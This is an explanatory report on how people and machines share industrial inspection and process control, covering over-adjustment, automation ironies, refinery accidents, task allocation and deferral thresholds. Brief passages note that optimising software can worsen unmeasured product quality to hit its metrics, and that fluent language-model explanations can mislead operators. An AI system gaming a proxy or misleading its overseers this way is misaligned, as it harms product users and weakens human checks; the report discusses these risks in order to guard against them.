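In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A plant could therefore expect to gain more from adding an expert to a mediocre detector than from adding a novice to an excellent one.

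The size of the average loss is less certain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. In an update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect newer experiments on generative AI and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This update is less relevant to most inspection systems because it left out simpler classifiers and covers much work, such as writing, that is unlike inspection.

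Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, which seems to conflict with the Siemens result. But "explanation" covers many things there, including reasons that the reader can't easily verify. A heatmap on a circuit board marks a location that a worker can check within seconds. It shortens the search, which is where human inspectors miss many defects.

A person who sees the machine's answer may also repeat its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge nearly 4,000 items, such as factual claims and the plans of AI agents, with and without help from a language model. They combined the answers of three people for each item. On questions the model got wrong on its own, people were right about 36% of the time without help but only about 21% with it. On questions the model got right, help made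 people more accurate by 7 to 12 percentage points.

These opposite changes largely cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the type of help. A plant that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its inspectors had become worse at catching the machine's errors.

The tasks were far from industrial inspection, and the comparison does not establish that the help caused the change. Still, we can use the earlier joint-miss formula to roughly estimate what a similar change could do in a plant. If a person misses 20% of defects, a machine misses 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the person catches 44% of the machine's misses. If seeing the machine's verdict reduced that share in the same proportion as in the study by Shi and colleagues, the person would catch about 25% of them, and the share of all defects that both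 miss would rise from 5.6% to about 7.5%.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

If inspectors record their own verdict before they see the machine's, the machine's answer cannot influence that first judgment. The plant can then combine the two verdicts by a fixed rule.

The evidence for this order is thin, and the closest comes from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, notes that AI for detecting bleeding in the brain performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists, but this is one result for one kind of scan. The Siemens and chocolate experiments both showed people the machine's verdict before they had made their own decision, so neither tested having people decide first.

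Delaying a verdict that comes without a highlight may do little harm. In the easier of the two chocolate experiments, the same people made about as many errors without the machine as they did when it showed a verdict but no highlight. But that machine was often wrong, and the more accurate Siemens machine helped non-experts even when it gave only a score.

The main drawback of having inspectors judge first is the extra labour. They have to search every item in full, so a plant like Silverline would lose much of the time it saved. Withholding the machine's verdict on only some items would take less labour. Inspectors may also search less carefully if they know a machine will check after them, as the people who inspected circuit boards with a robot partner may have done.

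If inspectors can freely change their verdict after seeing the machine's, they may withdraw a correct rejection because the machine passed the part. Keeping their first verdict on record makes such reversals visible.

### Showing where the defect is

Highlighting the location of a suspected defect has the best industrial evidence of the remedies here, provided the location is usually right. Before relying on highlights, a plant should measure how often they cover the real defect, separately for each defect type. A detector's accuracy in accepting and rejecting parts does not measure the accuracy of its highlights.

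Inspectors also need to know that the machine can correctly flag an item but highlight the wrong area. Müller and colleagues suggest making users more aware of this, but did not test whether it helps. A stricter rule would require inspectors who find nothing wrong in the highlighted area to search the rest of the item before accepting it. This takes longer, but only for flagged items, which are a small minority on a line with few defects and few false alarms.

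Highlights do not help every inspector equally. Müller and colleagues cite research on mammography in which highlights helped weaker readers but made the best readers worse. They also cite their own later work, in which a few participants stopped looking for further faults once the machine had marked one. Missing those faults does no harm if the plant scraps the item, but it could matter if a repair worker fixes only the marked fault.

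### Changing the workload

Müller and colleagues cite several studies in which people checked a machine's verdicts less when they were short of time, had additional tasks or found the verdicts harder to verify. Their own experiments fit this pattern. A misplaced highlight raised the error rate by 10 percentage points when the faults were mixed and mostly easier to see, and by 25 points when all of them were hard to see. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the lighting of the moulds, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase.

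This gives plants a reason to be careful about using all the time a machine saves to cut staff. At Silverline, mental demand fell even though one operator replaced three. That may mean the operator has attention to spare for unflagged areas, or that the operator has largely stopped searching. A plant could test this by giving operators a few extra seconds per item on some shifts and comparing how many unflagged defects they catch.

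## How do operators and automatic controllers fail together in running a process?

An operator or controller that misjudges a process affects every part the plant makes until somebody corrects the mistake, whereas an inspector who misjudges a part affects only that part, and a later check may still catch the error.

Most processes run under a feedback loop like the reflow oven's, in which a controller compares a sensor's reading with a target and changes a setting to reduce the difference. A person can do the same by reading a gauge and turning a valve. In both cases, some of the difference is chance variation, and correcting for it makes the process worse.

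### The two errors on a control chart

A control chart helps people tell chance variation from a real change. It plots readings over time, with a centre line at the process's usual average and a limit on each side, typically three standard deviations away. If the process is stable and its readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of readings fall outside these limits by chance, or about one in 370, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?* An operator who adjusts the process after one of these false alarms is reacting to chance variation.

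The opposite error is to ignore a real change, which is easy when the change is small. Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the example of a process with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The chart plots the average of each sample of four items, with limits of 1.5 and 4.5. If the process average moves to 3.5, only about one sample in 44 will fall outside those limits. A plant that samples once an hour would run for nearly two days, on average, before a sample fell outside the limits.

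Patterns inside the limits can reveal a shift sooner. NIST's example is a chart on which the first 25 points are above the centre line and the last five are below it. Rules for detecting such runs also produce false alarms. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* reports simulations in which two of these rules detected 88.5% of shifts of two standard deviations, but also signalled on 7.3% of charts with no shift.

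Control limits come from the process's own variation, not from the product's tolerance. A stable process can still produce some defective parts, and adjusting it after each one increases the variation.

### What over-adjustment costs

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a target. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still. Moving the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss scatters them more widely.

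Suppose that when nobody adjusts the process, each result differs from the target by a chance deviation e, which has variance σ² and is unrelated to the one before. An operator then starts correcting for the whole of each miss. The first result is off by e₁, so the operator moves the setting by −e₁. The second result is then off by e₂ − e₁. Correcting for that leaves the setting at −e₂, so the third is off by e₃ − e₂. Every result after the first contains two chance deviations, its own and the previous one with the sign reversed. The variances of unrelated deviations add up, so the variance of these results is 2σ², and their standard deviation is 41% higher than with no adjustment.

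Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces 15 drops from one of Deming's books. The largest miss was 5 with the funnel still and 10 with full correction. The average squared miss rose from 7.6 to 20.7. It more than doubled because the marbles in this short series landed on alternate sides of the target more often than chance would suggest.

Smaller corrections do less harm. If the operator corrects only a share f of each miss, the setting keeps 1 − f of its old offset and picks up −f times the latest chance deviation. Its variance V therefore settles where V = (1 − f)²V + f²σ², which gives V = fσ² ÷ (2 − f). Adding the chance variation of the next item gives:

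variance of results = 2σ² ÷ (2 − f)

The table applies this to a product whose tolerance is three standard deviations on either side of the target.

| Share of each miss corrected | Variance, relative to no adjustment | Items outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.27% |
| 4% | 1.02 | 0.30% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 3.4% |
| 150% | 4.00 | 13.4% |

A correction of 150% happens when a valve has more effect than the operator or the controller's designer assumed. If the correction reaches 200%, the swings keep growing.

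People over-adjust when they treat the latest result as a sign that the process has changed. In an experiment described in the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers with a catapult produced the most variation when they made whatever adjustments they felt would help them hit the target. Holding the catapult still and launching the same way each time reduced the variation significantly.

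Automatic controllers over-adjust when engineers tune them to respond too strongly to a noisy signal. In Control Global's *Methods to assess whether a change warrants correction via controls*, Russ Rhinehart, a retired chemical engineering academic, gives the example of a flow reading that varies by 2% of full scale because of turbulence, while the true flow is steady. If a controller opens and closes the valve in response, the true flow may start to vary by 1%, and the reading by up to 3%. Software that adjusts a recipe after every batch can over-adjust in the same way. Rhinehart proposes a statistical filter that holds back a correction until the evidence of a real change is strong enough.

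### When constant adjustment is right

Deming's finding depends on each deviation being unrelated to the last. If a deviation persists, for example because a raw material has changed, correcting for it improves the next result. Macgregor (1990) argues in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that the experiment's conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades.

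At a maker of car brake components, a critical distance inside the part varied from one unit to the next, and its average also drifted. The company had failed several times to program a correction based on earlier units before it asked the statisticians Grima, Puig and Tort-Martorell for help. Their paper, *Reducing variability of a critical dimension*, describes how they tested different corrections on records of nearly 10,000 units.

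The best choice was to correct 4% of each deviation and ignore extreme readings, which tended to disappear by themselves. On a stable process, a 4% correction would add only about 2% to the variance. Drift accounted for roughly 12% to 36% of the variance in the three lots studied, so the correction could remove far more variance than it might add. After the company introduced the correction, defects fell from nearly 3% to about 0.8%.

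### Errors that are peculiar to controllers

A controller keeps its sensor's reading on target, whether or not the reading is right. If an oven's sensor reads 5°C too low, the controller adds heat until the reading reaches the target, which leaves the oven 5°C too hot. A chart of the readings will look normal. A faulty control sensor can therefore cause the plant to make bad parts, rather than just let them through as a faulty inspection camera does. Only a separate measurement, such as one from a second sensor or a test of the product, will reveal the fault.

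A controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If deposits build up in a heat exchanger, for example, the controller may open the steam valve a little further each week, keeping the temperature on target until the valve is fully open. The temperature then falls, and the operator sees what looks like a sudden failure, although the fault has been developing for months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and recommended that the system also monitor its variables for unusual movements. A chart of the valve's position would have shown the fault developing while the temperature was still on target.

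Even an accurate sensor may measure only a proxy for quality, as in the reflow oven, where the controller regulates the heater and not the boards. This matters more when software searches for the cheapest settings that keep its measurements within limits, because it may save energy by worsening some property of the product that nobody measures. A plant can reduce this risk by regularly testing the finished product and giving the software hard limits based on those tests.

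Finally, a controller depends on a model of how the process responds, and the model may be wrong outside the conditions in which engineers built it. If a valve has three times its expected effect at high production rates, a cautious 50% correction becomes 150%, and a stable process then has four times its natural variance. The controller's software hasn't changed, so an engineer who looks only for a software fault will not find the cause.

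### Errors that operators make

Operators who supervise a controller must diagnose faults from what the controller shows them, so a wrong diagnosis is often a reasonable conclusion from bad readings. In the heat-exchanger example, an operator who sees the temperature drop might suspect the steam supply, because the deposits have not shown up on the temperature chart.

Operators can also lose track of what the automation is doing, a problem called mode confusion. An operator who believes the controller is regulating a tank's level when it is in manual mode will wait for a correction that the controller will not make. Bainbridge compares the problem to a human team with no clear division of responsibility. She also cites cases in which people set up automatic equipment incorrectly and did not notice because it gave them too little feedback.

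An operator needs time to take over from an automatic controller, even after realizing that something is wrong. Operators who control a process by hand already know its current state and have a sense of what it is likely to do next. Those who have only been monitoring must first work this out, and meanwhile they have to act on very little information. If the process starts swinging after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy correction is responsible.

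Too many alarms draw attention away from the problems they are meant to flag. False alarms alone can cause this. A plant that put 100 unrelated measurements on control charts and read each one every minute would get about 390 false signals a day, even if every process was stable. Real faults also create floods of alarms, because one blocked pipe can push many pressures, levels and flows past their limits within minutes.

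An alarm flood contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The operators responded less effectively because there were so many alarms, and their screens gave them no overview of the process. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

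### How the errors combined at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 170 other people. Operators were restarting a unit and had overfilled its tall distillation tower with flammable liquid.

The main level gauge at the bottom of the tower showed the liquid level falling while the tower was filling. Its reading depended on an assumed liquid density, which was set incorrectly. Liquid also becomes less dense as it heats, which can lower such a reading even when the level is rising.

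Two backups should have protected the operators from one bad reading, but the separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. The operators had no other indication of the level.

Given what the screen showed, continuing to fill the tower was reasonable. But people had already made the instruments' faults more dangerous. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the unit should not have started up because the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. One shift did not tell the next about the equipment's condition. The operators were probably also exhausted after working 12-hour shifts every day for at least 29 days.

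The CSB also found that the tower had a history of abnormal startups with high liquid levels and pressures. Because these had ended without disaster, a high level may have seemed less alarming. A better operator might have become suspicious sooner, but a working level instrument or a decision to postpone the startup would have been much more dependable.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Her reasoning has six main steps:

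1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. This usually means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After years of only monitoring, the same person may make it swing back and forth.
3. It also requires up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.
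4. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than normal running.
5. Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms have to do it for them, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarms fail.
6. The plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person. The operator therefore can't check those decisions as the computer makes them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote.

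She concluded that automation leaves operators with a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do. The most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The fifth step is too strong as a general claim. It relies on laboratory vigilance studies, but the IBM chip inspectors stayed accurate for half a day. The step probably still holds where Bainbridge applied it, because a control room where nothing happens for hours is closer to the laboratory than chip inspection is.

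The sixth step also has an exception. An operator who cannot check each decision can still check the results, for instance by sending a product sample to a laboratory. This works only if the check is finished before the damage is done, which is more likely in a slow chemical process than in one that can fail within seconds.

A more basic objection is that operators may get worse at takeovers while the plant as a whole gets safer. Suppose a manually run plant has 100 upsets a year and its operators mishandle 2% of them, causing two failures. If automation leaves only ten upsets for people to handle, they would have to mishandle 20% of those to cause two failures. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect the percentage to rise, but not to expect a tenfold rise. To know whether automation had made it safer, a plant would need records of how many upsets its operators handled and what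 percentage they mishandled.

Whether a person needs to take over depends on the process. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, as it is on many assembly lines. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. The difficult cases are processes such as refining, where an abrupt stop can itself be expensive or dangerous.

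Where operators may have to take over from the automatic controller, Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. She said training should cover general strategies as well as set responses, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She was sceptical of making operators write down readings to keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

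The experiments she reviewed also show that automation can help. In one comparison, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. Automatic control may therefore be most useful when operators are busy, though they still need to know which tasks it has taken over. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to her argument because society had become so dependent on complex technology.

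### AI controllers in plants

Some plants now use controllers that learn their own strategy. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents were directly controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents are specialised controllers, not language models, and use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest score.

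The agents run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Such units wash the gas with an amine solution that absorbs the acid gases, then use steam to drive those gases out so the solution can be reused. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and tested their reliability before connecting them to the real one. It introduced them in three phases and linked them to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions still applied.

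Amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by around 5% in initial results. Yokogawa also reported a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions by operators, despite changes in ambient conditions. These are the supplier's own figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

The savings are valuable only if the treated gas stays as clean as before, and the announcement gives no figures for its purity. Amine, steam and power are expensive and easy to measure, so software might reduce their use even if the gas becomes less pure. Aramco can check by comparing the gas's purity before and after the change, at similar production rates.

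Operators at Fadhili still intervene, but less often, which reduces both their work and their practice. Bainbridge's second and third steps therefore apply to them directly. Rehearsing takeovers on the simulator that trained the agents could help, especially if the rehearsals included cases where a sensor is wrong or the agents have moved the plant into unfamiliar conditions.

A language-model agent with permission to change settings would also be hard for operators to check. Bainbridge said that when people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods, and work at a pace, that they can follow. A written explanation may not meet that requirement, because language models used in inspection can describe defects fluently and still judge the item wrongly. An operator who approves a change because the explanation sounds sensible has not checked it against the process. Fixed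 limits on the size and speed of each change would give the operator time to make that check.

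## Which tasks suit people and which suit machines?

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Researchers have disagreed since 1951 about how to do this, and a single inspection line is enough to show where their approaches differ.

A plant that makes aluminium pump housings has to measure each housing's bore, search its surfaces for pores and scratches, and decide whether any scratch near the seal is acceptable. When defects increase, the plant also has to find the cause and decide whether to stop the line.

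### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people did better than the machines of the time and what the machines did better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
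| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever a machine does better and leave the rest to people. On the pump line, a gauge would measure the bore and an engineer would investigate causes. The list doesn't settle who should search the surfaces for pores, because that task involves faint patterns but is also repetitive. Inspection research points more clearly to a machine, because search is the step people are least likely to do well.

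Some entries in the list by Fitts and his co-authors are out of date. They rated people above machines at inductive reasoning and long-term memory, but machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, and no inspector can remember as much as a database. They expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

The list also compares a person with a machine as if only one of them could do the job. A camera that misses more pores than the inspectors do may still be worth adding if it catches some that they miss.

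The psychologist James Reason pointed out in 1987 that a machine should do any task designers can describe exactly, while tasks they can't describe exactly need a person's ill-defined flexibility. A plant can therefore move work to a machine by writing a better standard, without improving the machine. For example, replacing "no serious scratches near the seal" with a maximum length and depth turns a judgement into a measurement.

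Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend it as a theory of how designers have divided work, not as a guide for engineering decisions. Their defence is fair, but a plant needs a guide for deciding which tasks to give to people and which to machines.

### Automating by degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits each task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose a level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. They should judge that choice first by its effect on people's performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

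| Function | Bore diameter | Surface marks |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | A gauge measures every housing | Cameras photograph every housing, and an inspector can pick it up |
| Analyse | Software compares the reading with the limits | Software marks suspicious areas |
| Decide | Software accepts or rejects | Software rejects obvious defects, and an inspector judges the rest |
| Act | A gate diverts rejects | A gate diverts rejects |

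Deciding separately whether a machine should gather information, analyse it or make the decision is more useful than a single decision to "automate inspection", because these choices carry different risks. In the Siemens experiment, for instance, the machine gathered and analysed the information while workers decided, and the workers who saw only a score did worse than the machine alone.

The scheme doesn't set how high each level should be. One influential answer is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe the evidence in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Across 18 studies, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found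 a similar trade-off in a control task. People gained most when a machine carried out their decisions, but this also hindered their recovery after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the idea that more automation brings trade-offs in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They put licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and varied how much of a procedure the computer handled. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation, and the predicted changes in workload and in performance when the automation failed did not appear.

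Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not show how crews cope when the computer aid itself is wrong, because the aid kept working while a valve in the simulated plant stuck. They also thought that eight crews per condition might be too few, and noted that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

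*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* had already criticised the earlier evidence, pointing out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. It also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

The chocolate-mould experiment is more relevant to inspection than either side's evidence. People overlooked more fractures when the machine had wrongly passed a mould than when it had flagged it. This supports a modest version of the lumberjack effect, although the participants were not professional inspectors.

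### When automation changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills, rather than simply taking over part of a job. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They therefore rejected the question of who does what and argued that designers should ask how people and machines can work well together.

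If cameras take over the surface search on the pump line, the inspector will no longer pick up every housing, but will watch a screen, clear false alarms and try to notice when the cameras have gone wrong. See and colleagues describe this as a change from active inspection to passive supervision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) notes that full automation adds a monitoring task, which people do relatively poorly. Silverline's operators, for example, looked at the cooker hoods far less than before.

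The researcher Lintern replies that anyone who wants to work with engineers cannot abandon function allocation. Somebody still has to decide whether to buy the cameras. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of human-machine teamwork don't specify what to automate and are hard to test. They also show that Fitts and his co-authors foresaw much of the objection in their 1951 report, where they urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and recommended active roles for people.

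Dekker and Woods are right that automation changes a person's job, but a plant still has to assign tasks. It can apply their argument by treating each assignment as the design of a new job, and by testing the person and the machine together instead of adding up their separate scores.

### Trials of shared inspection

In 1993, Hou, Lin and Drury found that people, sensors and computers typically did better together than any one of them alone, according to See and colleagues. *Manual, Hybrid and Automated Inspection Literature and Current Research* (Kopardekar, Mital and Anand, 1993) instead described hybrid inspection as an occasional compromise where full automation was too difficult or expensive.

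*A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection* (Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani, 1998) found that, in a generic manufacturing set-up, the hybrid method took substantially less time and led to fewer errors than manual inspection. Mital and colleagues advised plants to consider the cost before choosing the hybrid method.

*Evaluation of best system performance* (Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2003) compared three ways of inspecting simulated circuit boards: a person working alone, a computer searching for defects while a person judged them, and a person and computer sharing both steps. Sharing both steps worked best, probably because when only the computer searches, the person never judges the defects it misses.

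Accuracy was best with a "risky" computer, which in signal detection usually means one with a low threshold for calling an item defective. To see why this can help, suppose the pump line's software has a d′ of 2.5 and 1% of housings are defective. An inspector checks only the flagged housings and confirms 95% of the correct flags.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defective housings flagged | 80% | 95% |
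| Good housings flagged | 4.9% | 19.6% |
| Housings to check, per 1,000 made | 56 | 204 |
| Share of flagged housings that are defective | 14% | 5% |
| Defective housings rejected after the check | 76% | 90% |

The lower threshold catches more defects because more of them reach the inspector. But the inspector has nearly four times as much to check, and most of the flags are wrong, so the inspector may learn to dismiss them. It continues to catch more defects only while the inspector confirms more than 80% of its correct flags (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76).

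*Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system* (Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2004) and *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems* (Master, Jiang and colleagues, 2005) both found that people's trust depended on whether the machine missed defects or raised false alarms.

These trials apply only partly to current systems. Jiang and colleagues assumed that people still outperformed machines at most visual inspection tasks. That assumption is no longer safe for familiar products, and when a machine outperforms a person, giving the person the final say tends to make results worse. Trials with simulated boards may also overstate the benefit of pairing people with machines. If the simulated computer misses defects at random, a person will catch more of them than when both have trouble detecting the same faint crack.

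The case for having people and machines both search for defects is more durable, because it depends on one catching what the other misses rather than on the technology of 2003. But it requires people to keep searching properly, and the experiment by Cymek and colleagues suggests that working with a machine can make them less thorough.

### A division by task

Measured against the errors that matter for each task, the evidence supports the following division.

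| Task | Who should do it now | Error that decides the matter | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Machine, where volume justifies the cost | Inconsistent readings | Cheaper, better 3D measurement would extend it to short runs and awkward shapes |
| Exhaustive search | Machine, plus a person where a miss is dangerous | Misses | The machine misses so few defects of every type that a person adds almost nothing |
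| Judging borderline items | Person, using the machine's measurements | Inconsistent verdicts | The machine matches experts as often as they match one another |
| Recognising new defects | Both | Misses of a kind nobody has described | The machine catches unfamiliar defects without rejecting many good parts |
| Finding causes | Person, with software searching the records | A wrong diagnosis | Trials confirm the machine's diagnoses as often as an engineer's |
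| Changing the standard | Person | A wrong limit that everyone follows | Tests tie the limit to how the part performs |
| Stopping the line | Either | Stopping too late or needlessly | The machine's alarms are right often enough to justify an automatic stop |

See and colleagues note that machines measure faster and more accurately than people in mass production, but that a short production run may not justify the investment. In 2017 they reported that automated optical inspection had improved checks of flat components at a US weapons plant, but that three-dimensional inspection needed further development. Someone still has to test the gauge with a part of known size, because an acceptance limit set wrongly affects every part the gauge checks.

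A person adds much less to **exhaustive search** as the machine improves. In the earlier batch of 100,000 parts, the person caught four or five of the machine's 10 misses when their errors were correlated. If a better machine missed only one, a person would have to check 100,000 parts to find at most one more defect. That might be worthwhile for a brake component but hardly for a decorative cap. This reasoning holds only if the machine's miss rate is low for every type of defect, not just on average.

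Some **borderline items** can be settled by measurement. In the IBM study, people misjudged solder bumps because they compared diameters instead of volumes. Software that measures a bump's shape could calculate its volume. It is harder to measure whether a stain would bother a customer. For such cases, an article in Quality Digest recommends that experienced inspectors label examples, meet to calibrate their judgements, and agree on rules for severity and for each zone of the product. Software can then apply the agreed standard at every site. If the experts agree with one another on 85% of borderline scratches, a machine that agrees with each of them 85% of the time matches their judgements as well as another expert would.

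Neither people nor machines are clearly better at finding **new defects**. There is little evidence that people recognise them, and anomaly detectors miss some too. In one benchmark, GPT-5 caught nearly all the defective items but also rejected most of the good ones. A model that caught as many with few false rejects would weaken the case for having people search for new defects. A plant can test a model on types of defect that nobody used when setting up the system. Meanwhile, it makes sense for an inspector to pick up some accepted housings and look for anything odd.

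Thibadeau (1981) argued in *Printed Circuit Board Inspection* that machine inspection should be combined with a machine **search for the causes** of defects. Software can quickly discover that most pores come from one mould, but it can search only what the plant records. At the stopper manufacturer, the cause was the lack of a standard, which no sensor would have registered. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a harmful adjustment, so the plant should test any proposed cause, whether a person or a machine suggested it, by changing only that one thing and seeing whether the pores disappear.

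Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, expect people's work to move towards refining inspection criteria and deciding on corrective action. Better image recognition helps least with changing the inspection criteria, because the right limit depends on what the customer needs and what risk is acceptable. If a leak test shows which scratches let fluid past the seal, software can calculate a scratch limit from the results, but people would still have to decide how many leaks are tolerable.

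Whether to **stop the line** depends on costs. Suppose a stop costs $2,000 whether or not the fault is real, and running with a real fault until the next scheduled check costs $8,000 in scrap and returns. Stopping is cheaper when the chance of a real fault is above 25% (2,000 ÷ 8,000). An alarm that is right 40% of the time should stop the line by itself, while one that is right 10% of the time should call a person to examine a few housings first. Where a fault could injure somebody, the machine should stop the line at a much lower probability, and any worker who sees the danger should be able to stop it too.

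### What happens to inspectors' skill

Under this division, people spend more of their time on exceptions and less on the routine inspection that taught them the job. In 1951, Fitts and his co-authors warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose skill in manual control. Bainbridge later included the same concern in her argument about process operators. An FAA design standard requires that users have an active role at any level of automation, partly because they may lose knowledge and skill in the long term if their work is passive.

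Oppermann and colleagues held workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers over two years. They concluded that inspectors may become dependent on AI and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions or diagnose problems. Their publication is a position paper and includes no measurements of inspectors before and after automation. The risk is credible, but its size in inspection is unknown.

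Inspectors who examine only flagged items probably lose some skills more than others. On the pump line, one in every 100 housings has a defect, compared with about one in seven of those flagged at the high threshold. An inspector who examines only the flagged housings therefore gets more practice at judging defects, provided they later learn which judgements were right. They get less practice at searching, because the software has already marked where to look. They also see fewer ordinary housings, and may become less sure which variations are harmless. New recruits could be worse off, since today's experts learned on thousands of easy items before others began consulting them about hard ones.

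Bainbridge's remedy for operators was a short period of manual control in every shift. Inspectors could similarly search some housings without the software's marks, but live production offers little practice at finding defects. At 30 seconds per housing, an inspector would check 60 in half an hour, and at a 1% defect rate those would contain fewer than one defect on average. A prepared set of parts would work better. It should include every important type of defect, because practice with one type may not carry over to another.

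Plants can also teach search skills directly. See and colleagues describe virtual-reality training for aircraft inspection in which novices watched in real time where experts looked, and then searched better. Oppermann and colleagues recommend recording past cases and corrective actions where workers can use them, instead of leaving that knowledge inside the AI. Such records are better at preserving knowledge of causes than at preserving the ability to spot a faint pore.

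How much inspection skill a plant needs to preserve depends on what it will do when the machine fails. If it can stop the line until somebody repairs the cameras, its inspectors may never need to take over the whole inspection. Tesla's Texas factory relied on manual checks for missing labels until it had repaired its tool, but a missing label takes little practice to notice. A plant that intends to check for fine pores by hand has to keep enough people who can still find them.

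## When should the machine pass an item to a person?

A machine that leaves borderline items to a person needs a deferral rule to identify them. The usual rule sets two thresholds for an item's estimated probability of a defect. The machine accepts items below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a person. The idea that a classifier may decline to answer dates back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026).

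### Setting the thresholds

Suppose an escape costs $1,000, scrapping a good part costs $20 and a review costs $1. No later check follows, so every defective part that the plant accepts escapes. If p is the probability that a part is defective, the expected costs are:

accept: 1,000p

reject: 20(1 − p)

review by a perfect inspector: 1

Review is cheaper than accepting when p is above 0.1%, and cheaper than rejecting when p is below 95%. Without a reviewer, the machine should reject any part whose p is above about 2%, where accepting and rejecting cost the same.

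Now suppose the reviewer misses 20% of defective parts and falsely rejects 2% of good ones. The cost of those mistakes has to go into the price of a review:

review: 1 + 0.2 × 1,000p + 0.02 × 20(1 − p) = 1.4 + 199.6p

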